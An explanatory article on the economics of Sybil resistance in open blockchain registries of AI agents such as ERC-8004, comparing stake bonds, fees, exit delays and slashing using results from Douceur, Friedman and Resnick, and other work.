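# Do stake bonds deter fake identities in open registries of AI agents?

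## Open agent registries, Sybil identities and bonds

An open registry of AI agents is a public list to which anyone may add an agent without approval. An AI agent here is a program that uses a language model to plan a task, then acts on the plan by calling other software, sending messages or spending money. Each entry is an agent identity, controlled by whoever holds its cryptographic key. The person or organisation behind the key is the operator. Nothing limits an operator to one key, so one operator can enter a thousand agents and present them as independent parties. One proposed deterrent is a bond, which is money the operator must lock for each identity and gets back on leaving. Whether bonds deter anyone depends on what it costs to keep the money locked, and may also depend on how that cost compares with inference cost, the cost of running the language model behind each agent.

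### The Agentic Web and its need for lists

Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026), in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, use the name Agentic Web for an internet in which autonomous agents deal with one another and with online services on behalf of users. Suppose someone asks a personal agent to get a contract translated from Portuguese. The agent looks for translation agents, picks one, sends it the file, pays a few dollars and checks the result, perhaps by hiring another agent to review it.

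AI agents can already exchange messages and tasks through Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), connect to tools through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), and attach payments to ordinary web requests through x402. But as Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, A2A and MCP only settle how two parties communicate, not whether either should trust the other. That hardly matters inside one company, where the same administrators set up both agents, but it does matter between strangers. Deng and colleagues argue that identity and authorisation, which are implicit with a human user, have to become explicit when machines deal with machines.

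A registry helps by giving the personal agent somewhere to search and each translation agent a fixed identifier to which past clients can attach a record. A company could run the list and vet the entries, as app stores do. But people who build open registries don't want a gatekeeper who could shut out rivals or rewrite records, so they put the list on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Programs on the ledger, called smart contracts, apply the same rules to everyone.

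### One registration under ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries of this kind on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft, *ERC-8004*, in August 2025 as an extension of A2A. The contracts went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026, and by October the tracking site behind ASPERN's *Overview* had counted 941,317 registrations across the chains it tracks. Draft status is a poor guide to adoption in this field. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of thirteen agent-specific Ethereum standards had reached final status, and that many drafts were already running in production.

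The operator of the translation agent starts by calling the "register" function on the Identity Registry, the first of the standard's three contracts. The contract creates a token with the next free number. The number, the chain and the contract's address together identify the agent everywhere. The token follows ERC-721, the usual standard for non-fungible tokens, so the operator can sell it or give it away, and the agent's record goes with it.

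The token points to a registration file, which the operator writes and hosts. The file gives the agent's name, description and picture, and its endpoints, the addresses at which it answers over A2A, MCP or another protocol. It can also list the agent's registrations on other chains and the kinds of trust check it supports. A later draft of the standard, on Ethereum's standards site, warns that the protocol can prove that a file belongs to a token but can't guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The operator can also register without a file and add one later, or never.

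The function requires no deposit, so the operator pays only gas, the network's fee for processing a transaction. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* describes these fees as dramatically lower on secondary networks such as Base than on Ethereum.

A participant in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, on the Ethereum Magicians forum objected that the result is a registry of service endpoints, not agents. A thousand entries may lead to a thousand separate agents or to one server that answers under a thousand names, and many may lead nowhere. This affects the cost of faking identities, because an identity adds inference cost only when a model does work in its name.

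Once the translation is done, the client can rate the agent through the second contract, the Reputation Registry. The client calls "giveFeedback" with the agent's number and a score, and can also include details such as two tags that name what the score measures and a link to a longer file, which may contain proof of payment. The contract rejects ratings from the agent's owner and from any address that the owner has authorised to manage it. But the rule blocks only those addresses, and clients don't need to register, so an operator can praise the agent from a new address.

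An earlier draft also required the agent to sign an authorisation, "feedbackAuth", before a client could rate it. That would keep out strangers who wanted to leave malicious ratings, but an operator would authorise its own fake clients. Another participant in the forum thread asked for the requirement to be removed, arguing that it inhibited honest feedback without solving the Sybil problem. Quicknode's listing of the deployed function has no such field.

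The third contract, the Validation Registry, is for checking the work itself. The operator of the translation agent names a validator and publishes a fingerprint of the data the validator needs. The validator examines the job and posts a number from 0 to 100. It might rerun the task, use special hardware that attests to what a program did, or check a cryptographic proof of the computation.

### What the standard leaves to others

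ERC-8004 mentions stake almost only in connection with validators. These validators would put up money and rerun the job, and could lose the money for a false verdict. ERC-8004 leaves their incentives and slashing to each validation service, outside the registry's scope. An agent's registration file may list "crypto-economic" among its supported forms of trust, but the operator types in this label, and no money in the registry backs it.

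Under the standard, only the checker puts up a stake, not the party listed in the registry. The checker's contract was missing from the main networks when Xiong and colleagues collected their data, up to 13 May 2026. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* documentation lists two deployed contracts, Identity and Reputation.

Whoever reads the data has to guard against fake identities. The draft on Ethereum's site acknowledges that Sybil attacks can still inflate the reputation of fake agents. It describes the protocol's contribution as making the signals public in a common format, and expects others to build reputation systems for the reviewers. The function that summarises an agent's ratings accepts a list of reviewers whose ratings should count, and the documentation of a software library for the standard, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, treats that list as mandatory to avoid Sybil attacks. This protects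 readers well if they already know which reviewers are real people with real transactions, but newcomers still have to work out which identities are fake.

### What an operator can do with many identities

A Sybil identity is one of several identities that a single operator falsely presents as independent parties. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, describes its author's own agent, which runs on three chains and so has three token numbers and three separate reputation scores. Nothing on the chains shows that these belong together, and the author wants the link to be public. Any charge per identity also falls on operators like this and on firms that openly run large fleets of agents, so their costs matter too when a proposed bond looks cheap for an attacker.

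Operators can use Sybil identities in at least five ways, and a bond may not work equally well against all of them. The most obvious is crowding search results. If one operator runs eighteen of the first twenty translation agents on a list, honest rivals are pushed too far down for buyers to notice, and a buyer who compares prices is mostly comparing that operator's own prices.

An agent can also inflate its ratings by creating fake clients and leaving itself glowing reviews. The developers of AgentBond warn of this in *ERC-8004*, a later page of the same forum discussion, where they describe their add-on. The same fake clients could leave bad reviews for a competitor.

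Fake identities give an operator extra votes wherever each identity gets one vote. In AgentBond, two of three reviewers must agree to settle a dispute between an agent and its client. If anyone could become a reviewer under any number of names, an operator with two of the three seats could decide its own case.

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Unlike the uses above, it requires only one identity at a time. An agent that cheats its clients for a month can leave the registry and re-register the next morning with an empty record.

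The last use of fake identities is to exhaust a service's resources. If a data provider gives each new agent ten free queries, an operator with a thousand identities gets ten thousand. The same operator can fill the queue of a service that takes one request from each identity in turn.

A fake reviewer or voter needs only a key and a little gas. A fake translation agent that buyers try out must produce translations, so its operator has to run a model, although one model can serve all of the operator's fake agents. Any comparison of inference cost with the cost of a bond therefore depends on what the identities are for.

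### Douceur's result

Fake identities were a concern in file-sharing and storage networks before they were one in agent registries. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur argued that without a trusted authority to confirm that each identity belongs to a different party, one party can pose as many, except under conditions that no large network can meet.

The argument starts from a participant who knows the others only through messages. The participant's only direct way to establish that two identities belong to two parties is to set a task that one party alone could not perform, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute or storing two large files at once. Suppose an attacker has ρ times the resources of the weakest participant whom the network wants to admit. If the weakest participant can pass a test once, the attacker can pass it ρ times. For example, if the network must stay open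 to someone with a laptop, an attacker with the computing power of a thousand laptops can get a thousand identities.

If the network tests newcomers one after another, an attacker can use the same machine to solve the puzzles for any number of identities. Douceur therefore requires all tests to run at the same time.

Having members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If q members' vouches are enough for admission, an attacker who gets q identities past the direct test can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members don't all test newcomers at the same time, an attacker with the resources for only one identity can present a different identity to each group of q honest members in turn. With 100 honest members and five vouches needed, the attacker gets twenty identities accepted.

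A system that tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of bad parties when each uses g identities. If the tolerance is one third and each bad party uses ten identities, one bad party in thirty is enough to reach the limit.

Douceur found one partial solution to the timing problem, and it resembles a bond. Computing power becomes available again as soon as a puzzle is solved, but storage stays occupied for as long as the tester keeps asking to see pieces of the stored data. Locked money is similar, because the same $100 cannot back two identities at once and anyone can check on the ledger that it is still there. A registry that removes an identity when its bond is withdrawn therefore prevents an attacker from using one deposit for many simultaneous identities. The attacker can still reuse the deposit for one identity after another, which is all that whitewashing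 requires. Bonds also don't solve the problem of unequal resources. At $100 per identity, an operator with $1 million to spare can hold 10,000 identities, and the bonds don't show who owns them.

The remaining option is a trusted authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a later literature review, found that certification was the most commonly cited remedy and the only one with the potential to eliminate the attack. It added that someone must still ensure each party receives exactly one certificate, and that Douceur had offered no method for doing so.

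### Bonds, fees and proof of stake

A bond is money that an operator locks for as long as an identity stays on the list. If the translation agent's operator deposits $100 in January and leaves in December with a clean record, the contract returns the $100, and the operator has lost only the use of the money. Slashing means confiscating part or all of a bond after a proven breach of the rules. If the agent took payment and delivered nothing, the contract might send $40 of the $100 to the client.

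A registration fee is not refunded. Gas is a small fee of this kind, and a registry could also charge its own, such as $2 per entry. If the contract destroys the $2 instead of paying it to anyone, the fee is a burn. Burning the fee prevents the registry's owner from getting it back. If the owner collected the fees, they could register their own fake agents for only the cost of gas.

On the *ERC-8004* forum thread, one participant proposed combining several of these. Every operator would stake money at registration, and after a confirmed failure the contract would burn part of the stake and pay the rest to the injured client. Someone who wanted ten thousand fake agents would have to "stake ten thousand times the capital." The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show how much staking that capital costs someone who gets it back.

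Much of the confidence in such schemes comes from proof of stake, the method Ethereum and many other blockchains use to protect their ledgers. Computers called validators propose blocks of transactions and vote on which blocks to accept. To run one on Ethereum, an owner must deposit at least 32 ether, the network's currency, and votes count in proportion to the deposit. An owner with 3,200 ether has the same weight with a hundred validators of 32 ether as with two of 1,600. Under this stake-weighted influence, an owner gains no weight from Sybil identities, so nobody has to detect them. The most serious offences are also easy to prove. Validators sign their votes, so two contradictory votes signed with the same key prove the offence, and the protocol slashes the deposit without a judge. To make the network finalise two conflicting histories, validators with at least a third of all the stake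 would have to sign contradictory votes and expose their deposits to slashing. Withdrawals take time, so it is hard to take the money out before the evidence appears.

Agent registries usually give each identity a full listing, review or vote, however small its bond, so an operator can gain influence by splitting the same money among many identities. An operator who poses as a thousand strangers also need not sign contradictory messages, so a contract may have no evidence for slashing the bonds. Proof-of-stake blockchains rely on both influence proportional to stake and evidence for slashing, so the reasoning behind their security may not carry over to a registry that has neither.

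## Theory: what a bond adds to the cost of one more identity

Proof-of-stake designers can ignore Sybil identities because nobody gains by splitting a deposit. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) turned this property into a formal test of rules for dividing a reward among miners, who contribute computing power to Bitcoin's ledger. A rule is Sybil-proof if miners can never raise their expected total reward by spreading the same power over several accounts. Dividing the reward in proportion to power passes this test, but using the square root of power does not. Under the square-root rule, two miners with 100 units of power apiece would each get half the reward. If one of them split into a hundred accounts of one unit, those accounts would have a combined weight of 100 to the other miner's 10 and would collect 91 percent of the reward.

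A registry with a flat bond fails more badly. It gives an identity a full listing if the operator has locked $100 for it and no listing otherwise, so an operator with $1 million gets one listing by putting it all behind one identity and 10,000 by splitting it. The bond stops the operator from splitting the money any further, so it works as a price of $100 per identity.

Honest participants' money also protects a registry less than it protects a proof-of-stake network. Under proof of stake, an honest owner's whole deposit adds to the weight an attacker has to match, but in a registry, an honest translator with one agent adds only one listing, however rich the translator is. If twenty honest translation agents have each locked $100, an attacker can outnumber them by registering 21 agents for $2,100.

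Many blockchains also require the deposit in their own currency, which might deter attackers because an attack could lower the value of their stake. A registry bond in dollars or ether lacks this deterrent, since it keeps its value however many fake agents fill the list. The deterrent may be weak even on blockchains. Gans and Gandal (2019), in *More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain*, point out that attackers will go ahead if they gain more than their stake loses. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, describe as weak the evidence that such attacks crash a currency's price.

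Xia and colleagues name staked collateral, fingerprints of the underlying model, and attestations by operators as possible bases for treating AI agents as distinct. Unlike the other two, collateral can only make each agent more expensive.

An identity under ERC-8004 currently costs little more than gas. *AgentValve* (2026) cites a finding by Xiong and colleagues that, on every chain they measured, one top rating lifts the median rated agent above a score of 90, which they use as a typical threshold for trust. The median gas cost of posting that rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and 0.42 cents on BNB Chain. The cost a bond would add depends on what an operator loses by posting one.

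### The cost of holding many identities

Economists who study false identities have mostly assumed that a new one costs nothing. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, instead assume that each one costs c. Every player chooses how many identities to use and what each one does. A player who wants to maximize profit therefore keeps adding identities as long as the next one brings in more than c.

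In a registry with bonds, c has four parts. An operator who holds n identities for T years can expect to pay

C = n × (F + r·B·T + q·B + k·T)

where F is the one-time fee per identity, including gas, and B is the bond. The cost of capital, r, is the return that the owner forgoes while the money is locked, as a rate per year. The share of the bond that the operator expects to lose to slashing over the period is q, and k is the yearly cost of hosting and inference, which is close to nothing for an identity that only votes or leaves reviews.

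If the registry returns the bond, the operator loses only the simple interest the bond could have earned, r·B·T. Budish and colleagues treat the cost of blockchain stake in the same way. They separate the stock cost of a coin, which is its price, from the flow cost of holding it for a period, which is its price times the interest rate. An attacker who holds enough stake for a short attack and faces no penalty afterwards pays only the flow cost. They estimate that this is less than twice the rewards all validators earn during the attack, however much the stake is worth. Slashing is meant to make the attacker's loss depend on the stock cost instead.

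The slashing term, q·B, can be far larger than the interest. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, assumes an effective detection probability of 0.805 for agents that defect and confiscates a third of their stake if they are caught. On a $100 bond, the expected loss would be about $27. But the term is zero for fake identities that never provably break a rule. Chitra, Penna and Schneider prove in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* that in networks where validators take on duties beyond consensus, no slashing rule can prevent both kinds of Sybil attack they define.

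An operator who registers 10,000 identities with a bond of $100 each and keeps them for 30 days has to lock up $1 million. Leaving aside gas, slashing and running costs, the bonds cost the operator only the forgone interest, which at 5 percent a year is about $4,110, or 41 cents per identity. A registration fee of $100 per identity would cost the full $1 million.

| | Bond of $100 | Fee of $100 |
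|---|---|---|
| Money needed at the start | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Money back after 30 days | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Interest forgone over 30 days at 5 percent | about $4,110 | not counted |
| Cost per identity | about $0.41 | $100 |

At this rate, an operator has to hold a bond for twenty years before the forgone interest equals a fee of the same size. To match a $2 fee over 30 days, the bond would have to be about $487. But if the registry confiscates the full bonds of more than one in 243 of these identities during the month, the operator loses more to slashing than to forgone interest.

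Whether 41 cents deters anyone depends on what an identity earns. Suppose an operator expects to make $50 of extra profit a month by taking eighteen of the first twenty places on the list of translation agents. The interest on eighteen bonds is $7.40 a month, so the attack is profitable. The bonds would have to be about $676 each for the interest to equal the extra profit. *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* generalizes this comparison. An attack is worthwhile only if the value of the attacker's goal, divided by the cost of identities, exceeds a critical value that depends on the application. With cost measured per identity, the critical value here is eighteen, the number of identities the attacker needs, and the actual ratio, $50 to 41 cents, is about 122.

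An attacker whose bond isn't slashed gets it back, so the bond costs only the return the money would have earned while locked. *AgentCity* sets its registration stake at a tenth of the value of the mission the agents will work on, so an attacker with ten fake agents must lock the mission's full value. For a one-day, $1,000 mission, that means forgoing 14 cents in returns. This stake therefore relies almost entirely on slashing to deter fake agents.

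Wang (2026), in *MEV-ACE*, does account for the return of the bond. MEV-ACE is a protocol that prevents whoever assembles a block from ordering other people's transactions for profit. Each identity locks a bond and may submit up to ℓ transactions per slot, the short period in which the network produces one block. An attacker who wants to submit k extra transactions in a slot therefore needs k/ℓ extra bonded identities, rounded up. Wang calculates how much capital this locks, but the deterrence condition compares the attacker's gain per slot with the interest on those bonds per slot, because the same bonds can back more transactions in every later slot.

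This condition is very hard to meet. An Ethereum slot lasts twelve seconds, so at 5 percent annual interest the bond would have to be about $526,000 to earn one cent per slot.

### Using the same bond again

In the 30-day example, the operator keeps the same identities throughout. If the registry returns bonds immediately, the operator can instead register 10,000 new identities each morning, use them, and withdraw the money that evening. Over a year, the same $1 million backs 3.65 million identities. The forgone interest is still $50,000, or 1.4 cents per identity, whereas a fee of $100 per identity would cost $365 million.

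An identity created only to post one glowing review could last a day or less. A $100 bond would then add 1.4 cents to the gas cost, which is less than the gas fee for posting the review on Ethereum.

Whitewashing, or replacing an agent's old identity with a new one to get a clean start, is even cheaper. The agent still needs only one bond at a time, so the only extra cost to its operator is gas.

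An exit delay makes this kind of reuse more expensive by keeping the bond locked after the identity leaves the list. With a delay of D years, the interest per identity becomes r·B·(T + D). If the delay is 30 days, an identity used for one day ties up $100 for 31 days and costs 42 cents in interest instead of 1.4. To have 10,000 new identities every day, the operator would need $31 million in bonds instead of $1 million.

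The delay costs an honest operator much less in proportion. Someone who keeps one agent on the list for a year forgoes interest for 395 days instead of 365, about 8 percent more. An exit delay is therefore one of the few adjustments to a flat bond that burdens throwaway identities much more than lasting ones. It does little against an operator who is willing to keep the same eighteen listings for years. It also adds little to the monetary cost of whitewashing. The cheating agent has to wait 30 days or have its operator lock a second $100 while the first is still held. The second option costs 41 cents, far less than the $40 that can be gained by taking a client's payment and delivering nothing.

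Blockchains use exit delays mainly so that a stake can still be taken as a penalty when an offence is discovered. Budish and colleagues show that if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive, attackers with a third or more of the stake can sell it before honest participants notice the offence. They use this result to justify Ethereum's long withdrawal delay, which is roughly proportional to the time honest validators are assumed to need to contact one another outside the network. A registry's delay would have to be long enough for a cheated client to notice the fraud and prove it.

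### Maleki and colleagues' cost function

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of resource let an attacker maintain many identities cheaply over a long time. It divides time into windows and counts an identity as active in a window if its owner allocates at least a minimum amount, r_min, of the resource to it. The cost function C(s,T) is the smallest total new expenditure that gives an attacker the influence of s independent participants in each of T consecutive windows.

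"New expenditure" excludes anything the attacker already has and reuses. The total is the cost of the initial stock, any new spending in later windows, and an overhead h(s,T) for coordinating the identities. Maleki and colleagues assume this overhead grows more slowly than s times T, as they believe it does in mining pools and services that stake on behalf of others.

They call a resource parallelizable if it has four properties, all of which are easy to see in the case of staked money:

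- Divisibility: the owner can split the resource among identities at no extra cost, such as $1 million into 10,000 deposits.
- Additivity of influence: total influence depends only on the total amount, however the owner divides it. This comes from the rules of the system as well as from the resource.
- Temporal reusability: what backs an identity in one window can back it in the next without new spending.
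- Identity transferability: the owner can move the resource from one identity to another without paying in proportion to the amount.

By their first theorem, C(s,T) = o(sT) for a parallelizable resource, so the cost divided by sT shrinks towards zero as s and T grow. In the proof, the attacker buys s·r_min of the resource in the first window, spreads it over s identities and leaves it there, buying nothing more in later windows. The total cost is then at most s·r_min + h(s,T). Dividing by sT gives r_min/T + h(s,T)/(sT), and both terms go to zero. For the same reason, the cost of adding one more identity doesn't grow in proportion to how long the attacker keeps it.

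The second theorem covers throughput-bounded resources. Each identity has its own channel with a maximum rate, and nothing in that channel can count for another identity at the same time or carry over to the next window. Each of the s identities therefore needs at least r_min of fresh spending in each of the T windows, so C(s,T) is at least s·T·r_min. For example, if a registry required a different person to answer a question live for each identity every day, an operator with 10,000 identities would need 300,000 answers in 30 days.

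Together, the theorems imply that the cost can grow in proportion to both the number of identities and time only if the chosen resource and rules lack at least one of the four properties. Maleki and colleagues classify resources as follows.

| Resource | Divisible | Additive | Reusable | Transferable | Growth of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining hardware | yes | yes | yes | yes | o(sT) |
| Electricity for mining | yes | yes | no | yes | linear in T |
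| Staked money | yes | yes | yes | yes | o(sT) |
| Trust in a social network | partly | partly | partly | partly | depends on the model |
| Work tied to a particular device | no | no | no | no | at least proportional to sT |
| Live human participation | no | no | no | no | at least proportional to sT |
| Rate-limited participation | no | no | no | no | at least proportional to sT, if the limit applies to a non-transferable channel |

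The condition in the last row rules out a limit of ten free queries per account, because an operator can open more accounts. Devices and people fit the definition only approximately, because operators can rent trusted devices or run them remotely, and can pay other people to take part or automate the answers. Inference, which isn't in the table, resembles electricity in that the operator pays again for each job but can use the same machine for any identity.

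Maleki and colleagues also calculated an attacker's share of influence when it has m throughput-bounded channels and faces 200 honest participants. The share is m/(m + 200), so an attacker with 100 channels has a third of the influence whether it uses 400, 700 or 1,000 identities.

### Where forgone interest changes the result

The first theorem is consistent with the claim that a bond puts a price on each identity, though it is easy to misread as saying that extra identities become almost free. The bound in its proof, s·r_min + h(s,T), rises in proportion to the number of identities, and 10,000 bonds tie up a hundred times as much money as 100 bonds do. Keeping the same identities for longer adds little to the cost. In Maleki and colleagues' illustration, which sets the coordination overhead at s + T, the cost per identity and window goes to zero only if both s and T grow without limit.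 If T stays fixed, that cost levels off at (r_min + 1)/T as the attacker adds identities.

The cost function greatly overstates the cost of staking over short periods, because it counts the purchase of the initial stock as spending and does not subtract the money the attacker gets back. For 10,000 identities with bonds of $100 each, the bound is $1 million plus coordination costs, whether the attacker leaves after 30 days or 30 years. A one-time fee of $100 per identity would give the same bound. But an operator who withdraws the bonds after 30 days has lost only about $4,110.

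It also leaves out forgone interest, which changes how the cost grows over time. Budish and colleagues, like Gans and Gandal, count the interest forgone on stake as a cost in every period. If r is now the interest rate per window, each identity costs r·r_min for every window in which it exists. The total for s identities over T windows is r·r_min·s·T plus the cost of coordination. The interest cost is proportional to both s and T, as is the cost of throughput-bounded resources in the second theorem.

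The two classes then differ only in degree. Suppose a window is one day and the interest rate is 5 percent a year. Buying a new $100 worth of a resource each day costs an operator 7,300 times as much as keeping $100 locked. Converting future costs to present value doesn't restore the difference in growth, because both totals stay finite even over unlimited time and their ratio is still 7,300. A factor of 7,300 is a good practical reason to prefer recurring costs, but it isn't the difference in kind that the theorems describe.

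Maleki and colleagues define the cost as new expenditure only, and they don't mention forgone interest among the six limitations they discuss. They cite Budish and colleagues for work on incentives and the cost of corrupting a network, which they treat as separate from their own question.

The paper also restricts its first theorem to additive influence and explicitly leaves all other rules out of scope. A flat bond isn't additive, since $200 buys one listing behind one identity but two listings when split between two. So the theorem doesn't strictly cover a registry that gives every bonded identity a full listing. The construction in the proof still works there, because an attacker can buy s bonds once and leave them in place, and each bond brings a full listing even though influence isn't additive.

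### What honest newcomers pay

Honest operators have to post the same bond as attackers. *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines "Sybil cost" as the extra amount that one participant pays for running several nodes, compared with what several participants would pay in total for running one each. By this definition, a flat bond has a Sybil cost of zero. A thousand independent developers with one agent each lock $100,000 in total, and so does one operator posing as a thousand developers.

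Kwon and colleagues knew of no open blockchain that had a positive Sybil cost without relying on a trusted third party, and they left open whether one could exist. They also proved that without such a cost, the chance of spreading power evenly among participants depends on how unequal their resources are initially. In their Bitcoin data, a miner at the 15th percentile had less than 0.0015 percent of the largest miner's computing power.

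Belcher (2019), in *Improving JoinMarket's resistance to sybil attacks using fidelity bonds*, made a similar argument about a market where bitcoin owners combine their payments for privacy. If a bond's value rises only in proportion to the money behind it, honest participants have no economic advantage over attackers, so Belcher favoured a rule that penalises splitting a bond into smaller ones.

Other defences that require resources have the same weakness. *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn* (2020) describes defences that make participants use up computing power, bandwidth or memory. Typically, honest identities must consume at least as much as the attacker does, and consumption stays high even when few participants join or leave.

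A larger bond can also drive honest operators away. In Gans and Gandal's model, anyone may join a proof-of-stake network, and nodes keep joining until the interest on their stake uses up their expected reward. If the network doubles the required stake, the number of nodes halves and the total cost stays the same. Registries don't pay out a fixed reward, and running an agent may cost more than the interest on its bond, so doubling the bond wouldn't necessarily halve the number of agents. But operators who expect to earn little would still be the first to leave. At 5 percent interest, a $100 bond costs about 42 cents a month, so an honest agent that would clear 30 cents a month before that cost isn't worth listing. The operator with eighteen fake translation agents stays, because each one earns about $2.78 a month.

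These calculations use one interest rate for everyone, as Budish and colleagues do for simplicity. In practice, an attacker may have much cheaper capital than a newcomer. A developer who borrows the $100 at 20 percent a year pays $1.64 in interest for 30 days. A fund with idle cash that would otherwise earn 2 percent gives up 16 cents. Someone who planned to hold the currency for years anyway loses almost nothing by locking it, particularly if the deposit keeps earning interest. A developer who can't raise $100 can't register at all. A flat bond can therefore keep out an honest newcomer while hardly affecting a well-funded attacker.

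A recurring fee, which *Quantifying resistance to the Sybil attack* proposes as a deterrent, avoids part of this problem. A fee of 41 cents per 30 days costs an operator with capital at 5 percent the same as a $100 bond, but doesn't require $100 up front. The fee is a quarter of the bond's cost for the developer who borrows at 20 percent and two and a half times the bond's cost for the fund with idle cash. A registry that never slashes therefore has little reason to prefer the bond. A bond is useful when the operator can lose the $100 if the agent cheats, because an operator who behaves well still pays only the interest.

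## Theory: when slashing keeps a replaceable agent honest

A slashable bond, unlike a fee, gives operators a reason to keep their agents honest. Reputation may give them another, since an agent that cheats its clients loses their future business. Under ERC-8004, though, whitewashing (replacing an identity that has a bad reputation with a new one) costs little more than gas. The size of the bond needed therefore depends on how much reputation still deters cheating when new identities are cheap.

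### Cheap names and distrust of newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a large group of players who meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After every period, a fixed share of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see what each name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free and look exactly like a newcomer.

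With permanent names, a simple rule keeps players honest: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the last period. A cheater gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, so cheating is worthwhile only for someone who will probably leave before then. With free names the rule fails, because the cheater can return as a newcomer and the others will cooperate again. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating forever once anybody cheats. This works in theory, but a single malicious player or accidental mistake would end cooperation for the whole group.

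Cooperation survives such mistakes if veterans cheat the newcomers they meet some of the time, as a form of dues. Newcomers put up with this because they will be veterans themselves next period. Veterans must earn enough more than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and return under a new name. If a tenth of the players leave each period, veterans have to cheat newcomers in about 58 percent of periods to create that gap, which lowers the average payoff by about 5 percent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population with occasional mistakes, as long as fewer than 30 percent leave each period. This is because transferring payoff from newcomers to veterans creates the gap with the smallest loss in average payoff.

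Dues take many forms. When people traded Magic cards online, the newcomer had to send a card first and hope that the veteran would reciprocate. A new translation agent might have to work for free until it had a record. An operator with a thousand new identities would have to do that unpaid work for each one, so distrust of newcomers also deters Sybil identities where buyers check the record. It doesn't deter fake reviewers if the registry counts a newcomer's rating in full.

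With an entry fee, newcomers pay their dues in money and can be fully trusted from the start. But a single fee has to suit both rich and poor. In an example by Friedman and Resnick, a tenth of the players leave each period, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. The fee then has to be at least 111 to stop the rich from cheating and re-entering, while a poor player can expect to earn at most 10 over an entire stay.

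Names that nobody can replace avoid this problem. Friedman and Resnick propose an intermediary that certifies one name per person for each community, using a cryptographic method that prevents it from learning which name it has certified. Players distrust anyone without a certificate, and cooperation is again almost complete, whatever the players' wealth. But the intermediary has to know who the applicants are, so it is the kind of trusted authority that Douceur considered necessary.

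### Honest service or one theft

In that game, a cheater gains the same amount whatever its reputation. Real clients entrust more money to an established agent, so it has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes this effect in a model of an agent that chooses in every period between honest service and theft.

The agent's reputation level measures how well clients rate it, and its maturity measures how much evidence supports the rating, with recent work counting most. Both range from 0 to 1, and together they determine v, the volume of business clients entrust to the agent in a period. In the numerical examples, v is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so an agent with a perfect level but a maturity of only 0.01 gets a tenth of the maximum volume.

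An honest agent earns a fee f on each dollar of volume. It can spend money on quality, which brings better ratings and more business later. It must also keep a stake equal to a share κS of its volume, and it forgoes a return of a per period on each dollar staked. An agent that steals takes a share θ of the volume, loses its whole stake, and pays κR to get back into business. The payoffs for the period are:

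- Honest service: f·v − a·κS·v − the cost of quality
- Theft: (θ − κS)·v − κR

The agent adds the value of its future business, discounted by a factor β per period, to each payoff. If β is 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now.

After a theft, the agent can keep its old name or take a new one. If it keeps the old name, its record stays mature and its level falls only as bad ratings come in. If it takes a new name, maturity and level both start near zero (0.01 in the examples). Gatta and colleagues show that, for an agent with a good record, theft is at least as attractive when it can keep its name as when it must restart, if the value of future business is otherwise the same. In their numerical solution of the full model, forcing a restart also generally shrinks the set of states in which theft is profitable. An operator in an open registry can choose whichever option is better,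 and a new name is better only once the old record is worth less than an empty one. The threat of a restart is therefore weak unless the theft shows up in the record quickly.

### The one-period stake threshold

Leaving out the future gives a simple test. Suppose the agent spends nothing on quality. Theft then earns more than honest service in the current period if

(θ − f − (1 − a)·κS)·v > κR

If the term in brackets is positive, the left side grows with volume, so the agent gains most by stealing when both its level and its maturity are at their maximum and volume is v(1,1). Setting the two sides equal at that point gives the stake above which theft no longer pays:

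κS = (θ − f − κR/v(1,1)) / (1 − a)

In their baseline, Gatta and colleagues assume a thief can take 70 percent of the volume (θ = 0.7), the honest fee is 6 percent (f = 0.06), and re-entry costs 5 percent of the maximum volume (κR = 0.05, with v(1,1) = 1). They vary a between experiments. If a is 0.02, the threshold is 0.59/0.98, or about 60 percent of the volume handled.

For an agent that handles $1,000 per period, the break-even stake is $602. If it steals, it takes $700, loses the $602 and pays $50 to start again, which leaves $48. If it stays honest, it earns $60 in fees and forgoes $12 in returns on the stake, which also leaves $48.

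With a larger stake, even an agent that considers future earnings has no reason to steal, provided that its standing after an honest period is worth at least as much as a new identity. The prospect of future business may still deter an agent with a smaller stake.

The forgone return hardly affects the threshold, which would be 59 percent if staking cost nothing. It depends mostly on how much a thief can take (θ). At a θ of 0.9, the agent would have to stake 81 percent of its volume, and below 0.11 it wouldn't need to stake anything. Escrow can lower θ. Under ERC-8183, another draft Ethereum standard, a contract holds the client's payment until an evaluator accepts the work. The agent then can't simply take the money, but the client has to trust the evaluator.

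A flat bond does poorly on this test because it stays the same as the agent's business grows. If a new identity costs next to nothing, a $100 bond makes theft unprofitable only up to about $153 of volume per period. An agent that handled $1,000 would make $600 by stealing, compared with $58 by staying honest.

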